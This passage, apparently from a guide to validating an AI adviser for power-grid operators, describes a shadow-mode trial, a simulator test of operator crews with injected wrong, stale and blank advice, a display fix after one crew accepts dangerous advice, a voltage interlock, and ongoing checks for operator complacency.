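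The adviser then runs in the real control room for three months with its advice hidden from the crews. At ten recommendations a day, that gives about 900 cases to compare with what the operators did. If none is dangerous, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of dangerous advice is about one in 300. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases are not fully independent, since conditions on one mild spring day are much like those on the next.

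#### Testing the crews

Eight crews of three operators take part, and a ninth tries out the scenarios beforehand. Each crew has two days of training, during which the advice is nearly always correct so that the operators can start to trust it. Each crew then runs eight 45-minute scenarios, four with the adviser and four without. In every scenario, four of the eight crews have the adviser.

| What the adviser does | Scenarios | Runs with adviser | Runs without |
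|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct advice | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Gives plausible but wrong advice | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Keeps showing old advice after its data stop updating | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Goes blank | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The testers arrange the runs so that every crew gets wrong advice exactly once. One of the two wrong recommendations relieves the overloaded line but raises the voltage at a distant substation. The measures in Spain similarly raised voltage across much of the network. In some scenarios, a neighboring company also refuses to change its exports until the next hour.

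To pass, every crew must relieve the overload within twenty minutes, and no crew may carry out the dangerous advice. Workload ratings and questions about the state of the network help explain the results but don't count toward passing.

The runs take 48 simulator hours and the training another 128, for a total of 176, or about four and a half weeks at 40 hours a week. With three people in each crew, that is 528 operator hours, not counting the pilot crew, the testers and any retests. Pooling crews with a neighboring company would divide these hours between the two companies, although the visiting crews would need extra time to learn the network.

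#### Fixing a fault

Suppose seven crews reject the wrong advice and one accepts it. The recording shows that the operator in that crew checked the overloaded line, saw that the plan would relieve it and approved the plan, but the predicted voltages were on another page.

The team records this as a discrepancy, and the designers put the highest and lowest predicted voltages next to each recommendation. The team then looks for other side effects missing from the page, such as a second line that would come close to its limit. New crews, borrowed from a neighboring company if necessary, repeat the test with a different substation.

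Eight crews would be too few to show that crews rarely accept the advice, even if all eight had rejected it, so the company shouldn't rely on the operator alone to stop a dangerous action. Simple software, using its own measurements where possible, blocks any plan that would take a voltage outside its limits.

#### Keeping the result valid

The company freezes the model for the season and runs a short crew test before each update, as with the feedwater controller. It also runs the test when a large power plant closes or a major line opens, because the network can change as much as the model does.

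Trainers also include wrong advice in the crews' regular simulator sessions without telling them. If crews start to accept more of it, the company investigates before they do the same on the live grid. Crews work one shift in ten without the adviser, and the company times how long they take to relieve an overload by hand. If that time rises from twelve minutes to eighteen, a crew that first spends three minutes rejecting wrong advice would need twenty-one, and the twenty-minute limit would no longer protect the line.
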